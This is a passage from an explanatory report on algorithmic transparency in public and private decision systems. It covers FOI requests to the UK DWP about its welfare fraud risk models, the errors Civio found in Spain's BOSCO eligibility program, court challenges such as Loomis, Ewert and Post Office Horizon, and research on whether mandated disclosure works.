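| July 2022 to February 2023 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| July 2023 to December 2024 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 7 | 24 | 16 | 4 |

An answer counts as full if the UK Department for Work and Pensions cited no exemption, so a full answer may still contain very little. Three of the seven full answers were about the General Matching Service, a data-matching tool. Requesters learned that a mismatch may result from a mistake by the claimant or an official, and that a mismatch alone does not start a fraud investigation.

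Together, the replies show that the DWP compares claimants' records with those of other bodies, such as the Land Registry and the Student Loans Company, and that it has developed at least five models that score claims for risk. The Advances model went live in May 2022. It scores people who ask for a loan while they wait for their first payment of Universal Credit benefit, which can take up to six weeks. A caseworker looks at each high-scoring claim and either approves it or asks for more evidence. To check the model's accuracy, caseworkers also get a random sample of other claims without knowing it.

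The DWP should therefore have a fair idea of how often the model is wrong. It refused to give requesters the error rate.

The DWP did release 44 documents. Currie and Spring labelled ten of them unredacted, 15 lightly redacted, two somewhat redacted and 17 heavily redacted. The unredacted ones include an organisation chart, minutes of meetings, a data glossary and guidance on data ethics. All 17 heavily redacted documents are assessments of risks to privacy or data protection, which the law requires before an organisation uses personal data in a risky way. A claimant could read the DWP's general advice to its staff in full, but hardly any of its assessment of a particular model. At an event held by mySociety, which runs WhatDoTheyKnow, Currie said that some assessments revealed little beyond the names of the systems.

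### A sentence in an annual report

Most requests followed an official publication, usually the DWP's annual report. The department wants to show Parliament that it is fighting fraud, so it mentions new technology there, often in a sentence or two. The 2017–18 report, which referred to "cutting-edge artificial intelligence", and the 2021–22 report, which was the first to mention risk modelling, each prompted a wave of requests.

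*Shedding light on the DWP Part 2* recounts requests that the charity Privacy International made to the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). In July 2019 the charity asked how the DWP chose people to investigate, and what its "cutting-edge artificial intelligence" was called, so that it could ask more precise questions later. It got its first answer after about five months of letters. It then asked nine more questions, including which data and criteria the DWP's data-matching system used to flag people. The DWP refused to disclose the data and criteria, saying that this would "prejudice the prevention and detection of fraud and crime".

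The charity's freedom-of-information request revealed that, as of March 2020, the DWP's artificial intelligence had no specific name and its techniques were "still in development". The charity did not learn how the DWP flags people, but it showed that the annual report had oversold the technology, a contradiction anyone could understand.

Other requesters asked what data the systems used, who had built them, what they cost and how much they saved. They also asked how many people the systems flagged, how often the systems were wrong, whether they treated some groups worse, and what caseworkers did with the results. Schmude and colleagues' interviews suggest that most people would not think of such good questions unprompted. The people who file these requests are probably unusually well informed, and some work for charities that file them regularly.

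### Grounds for refusing

The DWP relied on at least eight sections of the Act.

| Section | Ground | Example from the DWP requests |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Answering would cost too much | Risk assessments for its fraud intelligence service, which it later released |
| 14 | The request is vexatious | The manual for fraud investigators |
| 21 | The information is already available | Documents on safeguards for AI, some of which it later released |
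| 22 | The body will publish the information later | Its AI strategy and its list of AI tools |
| 24 | National security | Two requests about its early fraud-detection tools |
| 31 | Disclosure would harm law enforcement | Most full and partial refusals |
| 40 | Personal data | Details removed from data-sharing agreements |
| 43 | Commercial interests | Requests about the Advances model |

The DWP invokes the law-enforcement exemption because it fears that fraudsters will use the information to avoid detection. This fear is reasonable, because in 2019 the department found people sharing advice on social media about how to cheat the advances scheme.

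Amnesty International disagrees, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*. Amnesty argues that such systems often rely on characteristics like race or disability, which people cannot change in order to cheat. This is only partly convincing, because fraudsters can still lie about them. Currie and Spring cite a 2023 report in which the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, noted that fraudsters are more likely to say they are over 25, since that brings a higher payment.

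The DWP used the same exemption to withhold the list of features, the score that triggers a check, and the error rate. Its argument is strongest for the first two. It is much weaker for the error rate, because knowing it would not help a fraudster decide what to write on the form.

### People who complained got more

Between July 2019 and August 2021, four requests for specific documents produced lightly redacted copies, while general questions about AI mostly got partial answers or refusals. But from 2020 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also began using the law-enforcement exemption to refuse requests for specific documents, including training manuals and equality assessments.

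In four cases the DWP released documents only after the requester complained to the ICO. It released eight risk assessments after one complaint and five after another, nearly all heavily redacted. The four exchanges took between about five and fourteen months from first letter to last. Two other people asked for the Advances model's risk assessment and got nothing, while two who complained received it.

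The DWP may have changed its mind after the ICO intervened, without meaning to favour anybody, but people with the time and knowledge to complain still get documents that others do not. Someone waiting for a loan to pay this month's bills is unlikely to pursue a complaint for a year, and even if she did, the documents would contain nothing about her own claim. She would have to request her own file under data protection law.

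Journalists can sometimes get much further. At the mySociety event, Gabriel Geiger of Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, described the order in which his team asks for things. It starts by asking a press officer which tools an agency uses, what data they take, and whether a company supplies them. Then it makes formal requests in three stages:

- documents that should exist for any large IT project, such as risk assessments and contracts
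- caseworkers' manuals, performance tests, and the full list of variables with their weights
- source code, training data and the model itself

The first replies help the journalists make later requests specific enough to be hard to refuse. In Rotterdam, they spent a year and a half obtaining a system that predicted which welfare recipients were committing fraud. They tested it and found that it discriminated against women, parents, and people with low incomes or migrant backgrounds. Few charities could have run such a test, and even fewer welfare claimants could. Agencies also resist requests for code most strongly. In Spain, a dispute over the code of a program called BOSCO went to court.

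### The fairness analysis

In the UK, the most useful document for critics was a fairness analysis of the Advances model, which the DWP completed in February 2024. It compared the model's results for different groups of claimants and found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

People had been asking for such evidence for years. In November 2022 a parliamentary committee reported that the DWP had evaluated its systems' effects on protected groups, but that the results were inconclusive and unpublished. In *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust Commons committee warns*, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that the DWP planned to extend a pilot algorithm without publishing an analysis of its effects on equality. The National Audit Office's 2023 report disclosed only "some evidence of bias toward older claimants" in some models.

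After completing the fairness analysis, the DWP twice refused requests for it. In August 2024 someone else asked for a long list of documents, including the analysis and the DWP's AI strategy. The department withheld the strategy because it planned to publish it, but released a partly redacted copy of the analysis.

The Guardian published the findings that December. Big Issue, a British magazine, later repeated a phrase from the analysis, "statistically significant outcome disparity", in an article about another DWP tool. The campaign group Big Brother Watch then made the disparities central to its July 2025 report, *Suspicion by Design*. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Automating Universal Credit research cited in major reports*, the group also drew extensively on Currie and Spring's study.

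The fairness analysis was useful because it reported a result and named the groups affected. Critics did not have to test the model themselves, and the DWP could not easily dispute its own figures. Most of the other documents describe, at best, what the department intended to do or which risks it considered.

But a disparity does not prove that the model was wrong about any particular person or unfair to a group, since groups may differ in how often their claims contain errors. The DWP could partly resolve this question by publishing error rates for each group. When Computer Weekly asked about the criticism, the department replied that its staff make all decisions on benefits and look at all the available evidence. That does not answer a complaint about whom the model selects for checks, because a check can delay a payment even if the caseworker approves it.

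### Is the DWP disclosing less?

In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch accuses the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) of withholding information it used to disclose, and of going to court to keep details of the Advances model's data risks secret. The model scored about a million claims in a year. The group says the DWP has treated even the programming languages it uses as too sensitive to reveal.

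In 2019 anyone could read the roughly 1,000-page manual for fraud investigators at the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) online, and in 2023 the DWP referred a requester to it. The manual disappeared from the government's website in 2024. When someone requested it that year, the DWP rejected the request as vexatious, explaining that the guide was now on an internal site and no longer a single document.

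Currie and Spring's records are more mixed. In 2024 the DWP released the fairness analysis and a much less redacted version of the Advances model's risk assessment. Big Brother Watch has since cited fairness analyses of several pilot tools. The department seems to have become more secretive around 2020 and then inconsistent.

In *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (September 2025), the ICO ordered the department to hand over a list of AI tools it was planning to publish, apart from those it had already published. The DWP had 30 days to comply or risk contempt of court proceedings. But in April 2026, in another decision with the same title, the ICO let the DWP refuse a request about its algorithms because answering would cost too much. Requesters who do not know what a department holds tend to ask broad questions, which are the easiest to refuse on cost.

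Counting refusals misses some of the ways officials can make a disclosure useless. *Shadows of Transparency* (Zuijderwijk, Beerepoot and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine. Officials may release unsearchable scans of printouts, black out too much, overuse a vague exemption, read a request too narrowly, release so many pages that the answer is hard to find, or reply too late. They may also rename a unit so that later searches find nothing, stop writing certain documents, or move records into a more restricted category.

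The researchers measured the first six problems in 15,277 Dutch requests. On average, ministries blacked out about 4% of the text area, but the economics ministry reached about 9% in 2020. A broad exemption for the "proper functioning of the State" made up 4–5% of the exemptions ministries cited, but more than 15% at the health ministry in 2023. Ministries' average response times in 2020 and 2021 ranged from about 80 to more than 200 days. Files became easier to search after a 2022 law required accessible formats, so legislation can reduce at least that problem.

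These measures do not reveal officials' motives. A health ministry may black out more because it holds more sensitive records, and one of the six experts interviewed said the figures "should raise questions, not point fingers". A low average can also hide a serious omission, since an official can remove an error rate by blacking out a single number. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents received files so heavily redacted that they could not tell why the government had acted against them, although the agency had formally complied with the law.

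### Registers that nobody has to request

The list the ICO ordered the DWP to release was for the hub of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a searchable British database where public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. Currie and Spring want the DWP to publish its risk assessments and fairness analyses there, even in redacted form, so that everyone gets the same documents without complaining. Big Brother Watch accuses the department of refusing to meet its existing duties to publish details of its algorithms.

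A register is much easier for a lay reader to use than a formal request, but the agency writes the entries. For example, the information sheet that Yurrita and colleagues based on Amsterdam's register contained assurances about the data but no error rate. A public register also cannot show why an agency suspects a particular person.

Registers may be most useful for helping people write better requests. Privacy International spent months trying to learn the name of one system. With a complete register, anyone could ask for the fairness analysis of a named model, which is harder to reject as too broad or too costly. For this purpose, a short entry for every tool would be better than a polished description of a few.

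### American requests and private companies

In the United States, requesters have often found that the agency knows little. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman tested how much the public could learn about algorithms that local and state governments use. According to MuckRock's *How to FOIA secret algorithms and White House summits*, they filed dozens of requests across 23 states. Many governments replied that they had no relevant records, which, if true, means they had not documented how they chose or used the tools. Others said their contracts prevented them from releasing anything.

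The DWP said it lacked the information in only four of 51 cases. It had built the Advances model itself and usually had the documents, so the dispute was about whether to release them. By contrast, an American city that buys a scoring tool may never have received useful documents about it. In a separate study that year, Fink examined US laws, court rulings and agencies' replies to requests for algorithms, and found that both policies and practice were inconsistent.

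The law has since become less favourable to requesters. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, greatly widened that exemption, according to the Media Law Resource Center (2023). States have their own laws, but *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024) found that even where these define public records broadly, officials regularly cite exemptions, often for law enforcement, to withhold records about technology such as licence-plate readers.

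Agencies can also close a request because the requester missed a letter. MuckRock (2026), which runs an American website for such requests, reports that federal agencies are sending more letters asking whether requesters are still interested. If nobody replies, the agencies often close the case within days.

Even lawyers who represent many claimants may not find out how a system works. Tony Paris has represented people in Michigan affected by mistakes made by MiDAS, the state's system for unemployment claims. He told The Markup for *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) that he still did not know whether he had seen the system's formal algorithm. In 2021, more than 30 state legislators backed a bill to have an independent expert audit MiDAS, but the bill failed.

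*Transparency's AI Problem* proposes that governments use their buying power to make suppliers more open. They could consider a supplier's openness when comparing bids and require data sharing in the contract. This would work best before an agency signs, because a supplier whose contract doesn't require it to share data has little reason to agree to do so later.

Freedom-of-information laws rarely apply to private companies, so the refused loan applicant would have to ask a regulator for records her bank had submitted, and the bank could object. One of the researchers behind *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) asked New York's financial regulator for data on the Apple Card, a credit card from Goldman Sachs. In June 2022 the regulator granted the bank's request to exempt the records from disclosure. People who request an authority's copy of a technical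 file under the EU AI Act may face similar objections. A frontier developer's internal safety evidence is even harder to obtain, because there is nobody to send a request to unless the developer has given the evidence to a public body.

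## Which documents have won real challenges?

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, called the *bono social*, and a government program named BOSCO checks who qualifies. Electricity companies submit their customers' applications to BOSCO and pass on the results, and no public employee looks at the case. In 2019 Civio, a charity that monitors public bodies, found that BOSCO was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount. Civio worked this out from the program's functional specification, which describes in plain language what the program should do, and from its test documents. It never saw the source code, which the government refused to release.

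### A second calculator

An October 2017 decree changed who could get the discount, and existing recipients had to apply again. Many found the process confusing, so Civio and Spain's competition regulator built an online tool that told people whether they met the new rules. According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), the tool helped more than 300,000 people.

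Some users reported that their electricity company had turned them down even though the tool had found them eligible. Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* recounts that the charity checked these cases and began to suspect the government's program.

When two programs disagree about the same person, at least one is wrong. In the loan case, 200 equally accurate models could disagree about an applicant without anyone knowing which were right. Here both programs applied a published rule, so anyone could look it up to see which was right.

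In February 2019 Spain's federation of large families complained to the competition regulator that electricity companies were obstructing its members' applications, and by July it had collected 362 complaints. CNMC's *Resolución Expte. S/0015/19 Bono Social* (2020), the regulator's decision on the complaint, describes repeated refusals with no proper reason. One used a phrase meaning roughly "closed, inadmissible result", and the companies said such wording came from the ministry. Most of the complaints the federation sorted by cause concerned unanswered applications or repeated demands for paperwork, so the BOSCO program may have caused only a few. The federation had hundreds of cases but no description of the program, and it directed its complaint at the companies.

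Civio asked the ministry for the source code, the functional specification and the test results. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to Spain's Transparency Council. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) records that in February 2019 the Council granted access to the technical specification, the results of tests against the functional specification, and any other document that explained how the program worked. The Council refused access to the source code.

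### Two errors and the rule they broke

BOE's *Real Decreto 897/2017, de 6 de octubre* (2017), the decree as Spain's official gazette publishes it, lists the conditions in Article 3. A household needs to meet only one of them. In 2018 there were three:

- its income is below a threshold that depends on the size of the household
- it holds an official large-family certificate, whatever its income
- everyone in it with an income receives the minimum retirement or permanent-disability pension and has little other income

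A program that follows this rule should refuse an applicant only after all three conditions have failed. BOSCO sometimes stopped earlier.

When a large family applied for the discount, BOSCO tried to look up its tax records. If the family had not agreed to this, the program returned the message "Calculation can't be performed", which the electricity company passed on. The family then went without the discount, even though it had a valid certificate and its income did not affect its eligibility.

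The designers may have confused two discounts. A large family's income does matter for the larger one, which goes to households that count as "severely vulnerable". The ministry, MITECO, now explains in its *Preguntas frecuentes* (FAQ) that companies check a large family's income only for this larger discount. A 2020 application form from the electricity company Regsiti also separates the two, with one box for families who want the income check and another for those who decline it.

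Article 7 requires household members to let the ministry collect information from other public bodies to check the conditions of the discount. Income is not a condition for a large family seeking the ordinary discount. This weakens a defense the ministry could have made of the program, that a family that withheld consent had sent in an incomplete application.

The other error affected widowed pensioners. In an invented case, a widow lives alone on a widow's pension of €9,000 a year and applies as a pensioner because she thinks of herself as one. BOSCO correctly rejects her under the pensioner condition, which covers only retirement and disability pensions, but it does not check whether she qualifies on income. Her income is well below the threshold, now €12,600 for someone living alone, so the decree entitles her to the discount even though she applied by the wrong route. That mistake was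 easy to make because Regsiti's form told applicants to tick only one box, or none if they were applying on income.

AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, an article from a German research and advocacy group, describes this error in reverse, with a widowed retiree who applied on the basis of income but should have qualified as a pensioner. Civio's version fits the decree better, because a widow's pension does not meet the pensioner condition. AlgorithmWatch also reports more than half a million refusals, but nobody seems to have published how many of them these errors caused. Civio says it worked with the authorities to reduce the problems it found.

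### What a specification can show and what code can show

Civio could find both errors by reading the decree and the specification because both are written in words. The specification described a design that contradicted the law, so even a program that followed it perfectly would still have refused eligible people. Finding another kind of error would have required different documents.

| What the challenger compares | What a mismatch reveals | Who can make the comparison |
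|---|---|---|
| The law and a refusal | This decision is wrong, for an unknown reason | The applicant or an adviser |
| The law and the functional specification | The design is wrong for everyone in the same situation | Anybody who can follow the rules |
| The law and the test cases | The developers expected a wrong answer, or never tried a situation | Anybody who can follow the rules |
| The specification and the source code | The program departs from its design | A programmer |

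If BOSCO's specification had described all three conditions correctly but a programmer had mistyped the income threshold, Civio would have found no error in the specification. A test case could have exposed the mistake only if it used an income close to the threshold. The code would have shown it directly, which is why Civio kept asking for the code after finding the design errors. The judge who first rejected its claim had assumed, by Civio's account, that BOSCO applied the rules as written, although he had not seen the code either.

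For someone without technical training, the specification is still the better document to start with. With it, an applicant can say "the program asks large families for tax records that the decree does not require" instead of "the computer refused me", and could take that claim to a consumer office. Under Article 8 of the current decree, these offices hear disputes about the discount, and an electricity company must award the discount if the office upholds the complaint.

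Code can also be misleading on its own. It shows what a program does, but a reader needs the law or the specification to know what it should do. A programmer could read every line of the pensioner check, confirm that it handled pension types correctly, and miss that the program should then have checked the widow's income.

### The Supreme Court's order

Civio went to court for the source code in 2019 and lost twice. The lower courts accepted that the code was the state's intellectual property and that releasing it would be dangerous. A government IT official had warned that attackers might use the code to get into applicants' records, including information on whether they were victims of domestic violence, or to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers.

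The National High Court also reasoned that BOSCO was only a tool. Whatever the program did, an applicant could still challenge the resulting decision, and a court would judge it by the law. That is fair for individual appeals, since a large family with a certificate does not need the code to prove that it qualifies. But a family told only "Calculation can't be performed" may not realise that it has anything to appeal, and even if it appeals and wins, BOSCO will give the next family the same answer.

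Spain's Supreme Court overturned these rulings in September 2025 and held that the government must provide the code. Civio reports that the judges gave weight to the fact that BOSCO made the decision automatically and gave no reasons, and that any error in it would have a "multiplier effect" across thousands of people. They thought the intellectual property argument was weaker for a program that the state owns and does not sell. They accepted that releasing code can carry security risks but required the government to identify the risks in the particular case, since otherwise the same argument would block every request for public code. They added that outside scrutiny can uncover weaknesses and help fix them.

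At the hearing, Civio had offered to accept only the code that makes the decision, to check it against the decree. This would have met much of the security objection, because the code that connects BOSCO to other databases could have stayed secret. The same compromise would be sensible in similar disputes.

The order has not yet added any evidence against BOSCO. Civio had found both known errors six years earlier, and it wants the code to look for others. So far the ruling is mainly useful as a precedent, because people who ask a Spanish public body for code can now cite it against a blanket refusal.

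It is unclear whether the government has handed over the code. Civio's undated page *Towards transparency of automated decisions* lists the case files the charity has published, which include the functional specification and a set of use cases but no source code. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, describes a €25,000 grant to Civio from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports litigation. As of August 2026, Civio was preparing new requests to other public bodies and planned to record which ones were failing to comply with the ruling. Vink does not mention whether Civio had received BOSCO's code.

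### When no rule gives the right answer

BOSCO applies written rules, so Civio could use the decree to work out the correct answer for every applicant. A bank's scoring model learns its rules from data on past customers, and no law specifies what score the loan applicant should have got. A functional specification could list the model's inputs and describe what the score is meant to predict, but a reader could not use it to work out that 74% should have been 83%.

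Some questions about a learned model do have known answers. A loan applicant's payslips show what her income was. The bank can also commit in writing to rules that every score must follow, for example that a higher income never lowers a score, or that a change of name has no effect. Software testers call checking such rules metamorphic testing. They compare the outputs for two related inputs, so they don't need to know the right output for either. If the bank published its rules and let the applicant submit a pair of applications, she could catch the model breaking one, though a model could follow every rule and still be wrong about her.

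Later outcomes can serve as the right answers when checking a model's decisions across a group of people. A bank sees which of the people it accepts repay, but not whether those it refused would have. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of them. The results could show that the model was too harsh on people with one credit card, though they would not prove that any particular refusal was wrong. The British welfare department similarly checks randomly chosen claims.

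A general-purpose model has even less of a fixed standard, because many answers to a question may be acceptable. The closest equivalent to the decree is the developer's published rules on how the model should behave. A reader could check a transcript against a rule such as "the model must not claim to be human", but not against one such as "the model should be helpful".

### The document that mattered

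Courts and regulators have considered several systems for which nobody could look up the right answer. Challengers won some of these cases without proving that a particular score was wrong.

| Case | What the challenger had | What it could establish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers (2017) | Scores that nobody outside the supplier could reproduce | Teachers had no way to detect a mistake | Settlement restricting use of the scores |
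| *State v. Loomis* (2016) | His score and the answers behind it | Whether the recorded answers were right | Lost |
| *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) | Proof that research was missing | Nobody had shown that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners | Won |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) | The formula and its underlying data | The state had built the formula on poor records | Won |
| Post Office Horizon (2019) | The supplier's log of known errors | Software faults could create false debts | Won |
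| *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* (2023) | Patterns in who was rejected | Age alone changed the result | $365,000 settlement |

Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS, the company that sold the system, treated its method as a trade secret. The teachers' union sued, and even its expert, who had limited access to the system, could not reproduce the scores.

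A federal judge let the union's main claim go to trial in 2017. He reasoned that data-entry or coding errors could make a score wrong, and that teachers had no way of finding out. The district did not check the scores itself. It had told teachers that it would not correct one person's score, because rerunning the analysis was expensive and might change everybody else's. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

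The union won because a document was missing. The absence mattered because the US Constitution requires a public employer to follow a fair procedure before taking away a job that the law protects. The loan applicant has no such protection against a private bank, so the bank's secrecy would not win her case.

Eric Loomis also brought a constitutional challenge and lost. A Wisconsin judge had sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS that rated him a high risk. Loomis objected that the company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it weighed his answers. The state's Supreme Court ruled that he could check whether the answers and criminal record in the report were correct, and that the judge had not relied on the score alone.

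The court did order that future reports include written warnings to judges that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders as high risk too often. Like the limitations section of a model card, these warnings can help a defendant argue that judges should be cautious, but they do not help him show that his own score is wrong.

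Canada's Supreme Court treated a similar gap as a breach of the law. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected to the psychological and risk tests that the prison service used on Indigenous people. The service had known for years about doubts over whether the tests worked for them, but had not done the research to find out. The court held that the service had breached its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to make sure its information about prisoners was accurate. Ewert did not have to prove that his scores were wrong. A lay reader could use a model card in the same way if the card showed that nobody had tested the model on people like her and a law required the deployer to have done so.

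In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula that set their care budgets. The state had derived the formula statistically from past cases, so it was closer to a learned model than to BOSCO. After a court ordered the state to disclose it, the claimants' experts could examine how the state had built it. Their lawyer, Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union, later said that officials had thrown out about two-thirds of the records because of errors and implausible entries, and had based the formula on the rest. A judge can understand this objection without knowing statistics, but someone with training had to find it.

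### A log of known errors

The British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office made the branch managers repay it, and between 1999 and 2015 it prosecuted hundreds of them. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the managers had only their own accounts of what happened and the figure on the screen.

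Fujitsu's support staff kept a log of known errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, describing each fault, its symptoms and how to deal with it. When about 550 branch managers sued the Post Office, it resisted disclosing the log. Once the managers had the log, their expert could match faults to unexplained losses. In one example, a manager in Dalmellington, Scotland, was moving £8,000 in cash between two sites. The screen froze, she pressed a key several times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left her £24,000 short.

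In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls, and that the early version of the system was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament later overturned hundreds more.

With an error log, unlike a specification, nobody needs to know the right output in advance, because the supplier's own staff have already recognised the output as wrong. An error log could therefore work for learned models and for frontier models, whose developers also keep records of incidents. Its entries are often written in ordinary words, since support staff have to recognise the symptoms that users describe. But the log cannot show that a particular person was affected. A branch manager still had to match the entry to her own transactions, which required the branch's data. The log also contains only the errors that somebody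 noticed and wrote down, so it may be short because the system is reliable or because errors went unrecorded.

### Catching a system by its outputs

Sometimes the challenger needs no internal document. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One woman applied with her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. The next day she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a later one, and the company offered her an interview.

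Her two applications amounted to a metamorphic test that she ran herself. Her age should have made no difference, whether or not she was the best candidate. The EEOC could then examine how the software had treated other applicants, and found that the software had rejected more than 200 of them because of their age. Stewart presents the case as one won on patterns in outputs, but the company settled for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the evidence.

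Testing with paired applications suits learned models, since it works without knowing how a system reaches its answer. But iTutorGroup's rule was crude, and one pair was enough to expose it. If a model only slightly lowered the scores of older applicants, most pairs would get the same result, and it might take hundreds to reveal the pattern. A rejected applicant could not run that many, though an agency or a union could.

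### What 168 cases can prove

Stewart's collection, published in March 2026, covers disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025 in employment, housing, credit, health care, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms. He recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained and whether they won. A win could be a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

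| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Undecided | Share of decided cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with access won 101 of 109 decided cases (the first two rows combined). The only win without access was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefit system after a public outcry. Among challengers who had evidence, 94% won both when the organisation had given them a detailed explanation and when it had given none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

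Stewart lists several reasons why the gap in win rates may be misleading, and he does not claim that giving people evidence makes them about ten times as likely to win. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, people who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong tend to drop their claims, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong.

The challengers' resources matter too. Government agencies brought 34 of the decided cases and had access to evidence in all of them. An agency can demand records before it decides whether to act, and it can choose cases it expects to win. The challengers who most resemble the loan applicant are people who represented themselves or had only a private lawyer. Among them, 17 of the 23 with access to evidence won, compared with 1 of the 9 without it. The gap is still large, but both groups are small.

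Part of the result also follows from the definition of access, because in borderline cases a specific, testable claim was enough to count as partial access. In at least six cases, the challengers were suing to get information, as CK did in Austria. When they succeeded, Stewart counted them as having both access and a win, so access and winning were almost bound to coincide in those cases.

Stewart coded every case himself. He recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access for 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that another person would agree. Some of his choices look doubtful. Loomis saw his own risk scores, which Stewart's written rules count as partial access, but Stewart lists him under "none". The iTutorGroup case is listed under "full", although Stewart describes its evidence as a pattern in the outputs. All six losses with full access are lawsuits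 against online platforms. The courts dismissed them early, before the platforms had to hand over their internal evidence, but Stewart says they failed despite complete scrutiny of the algorithms.

The totals do not quite match the list of cases in the same paper, either. The list shows 94 wins in 101 decided cases with access, and 1 in 14 without. Three disputes, involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, may explain part of the difference. Stewart's text cites them as examples of challengers who had evidence and still lost, but the list records all three as having no access. Corrections of this size would not close the gap in win rates between the two groups, but so few cases lacked access that each one noticeably affects that group's rate.

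The undecided cases leave more room for doubt. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 had not ended, compared with 31 of the 140 with access. Stewart found that even if three-quarters of the undecided cases with access failed, about 75% of all cases with access would still succeed.

A cautious reading is that people who go to a court or regulator without specific evidence rarely win. Access to evidence therefore looks necessary in most disputes, but we cannot tell how many of the losers would have won with it. The collection also does not record which documents the winners used, so we cannot use it to judge whether a specification helps more than an error log or a table of outcomes. It includes neither BOSCO nor the Houston case. Houston would be hard to classify, because the union's expert saw part of the system and the teachers won by showing that this access was not enough to check a single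 score.

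## When does disclosure lead people to act?

Most of the challengers who won these cases had to fight for their evidence. Mandatory disclosure laws are meant to spare people that fight by requiring organisations to provide information routinely. Lawmakers have tried this for mortgages, medicines, food and much else, but most readers ignore what they receive. American credit reports are an exception. People dispute them in huge numbers, although the disputes often fail.

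### Why most disclosures fail

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that mandatory disclosure rules usually fail because they depend on too many things going right. Lawmakers have to choose useful information, organisations have to present it honestly, and readers have to read it, understand it and use it.

Most people do not read disclosures. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Skipping it is sensible, since the terms will never matter to most customers.

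People who read a disclosure often lack the vocabulary or arithmetic to understand it. A simpler version helps, but simplifying the terms of a complicated product means leaving some of them out.

Understanding a disclosure may still not be enough for people to act on it. A borrower can understand every fee on a mortgage form without knowing which fees are unusually high or how to weigh them against the interest rate. Those judgments take experience, which a form cannot supply. Many people would also rather leave the decision to somebody they trust.

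Finally, each disclosure seems like a small burden, so lawmakers keep adding more, and readers have less time for each. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, describes their imagined day in the life of someone who reads every disclosure. Breakfast becomes "a slog", and the person pauses the morning news to read the fine print in a commercial.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) conclude in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that they overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

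Their argument is stronger against model cards than against refusal letters. Most of the disclosures they criticise reach people before a choice, when nothing has gone wrong. The loan applicant has just been refused, so she has a reason to read the letter. A document can also help expose a fault even if only one union or charity understands it. But the applicant still has to understand her letter and be able to use it, and a reason like "insufficient credit history" gives her little to use.

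### Information that fits a choice

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied 18 disclosure policies and found that many fail because the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is for. They think disclosure can work if people notice the information while making a decision they already face, and choose differently because of it. The organisation must then notice the change and improve to win them back.

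Disclosure can lead to action even when few of the people affected read it. Since 1975 American banks have had to report where they make home loans, and since 1990 they have also had to report the race and income of applicants. Few borrowers look at these figures, but neighbourhood groups used them to object when banks asked regulators to approve mergers. Because a delayed merger is expensive, banks often responded by promising to lend more in the neighbourhoods concerned.

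Customers who dislike what a company discloses can usually go elsewhere, which puts pressure on the company to change. This pressure is weak in many disputes over scoring. Credit bureaus sell their reports to lenders, and the people described in those reports cannot opt out. Welfare claimants cannot choose another agency. These organisations will respond only if a law makes them.

### Restaurant grades

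Restaurant hygiene grades seem to fit Fung and colleagues' account well. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed an A, B or C near the entrance, based on their latest inspection. A diner sees the grade while deciding whether to go in and needs no training to understand it.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurants' inspection scores rose after the grades appeared. Restaurants with an A took in nearly 6% more money, and those with a C took in slightly less. The number of people in hospital with food-borne illnesses fell by 20%. For years this was the standard example of disclosure improving public health.

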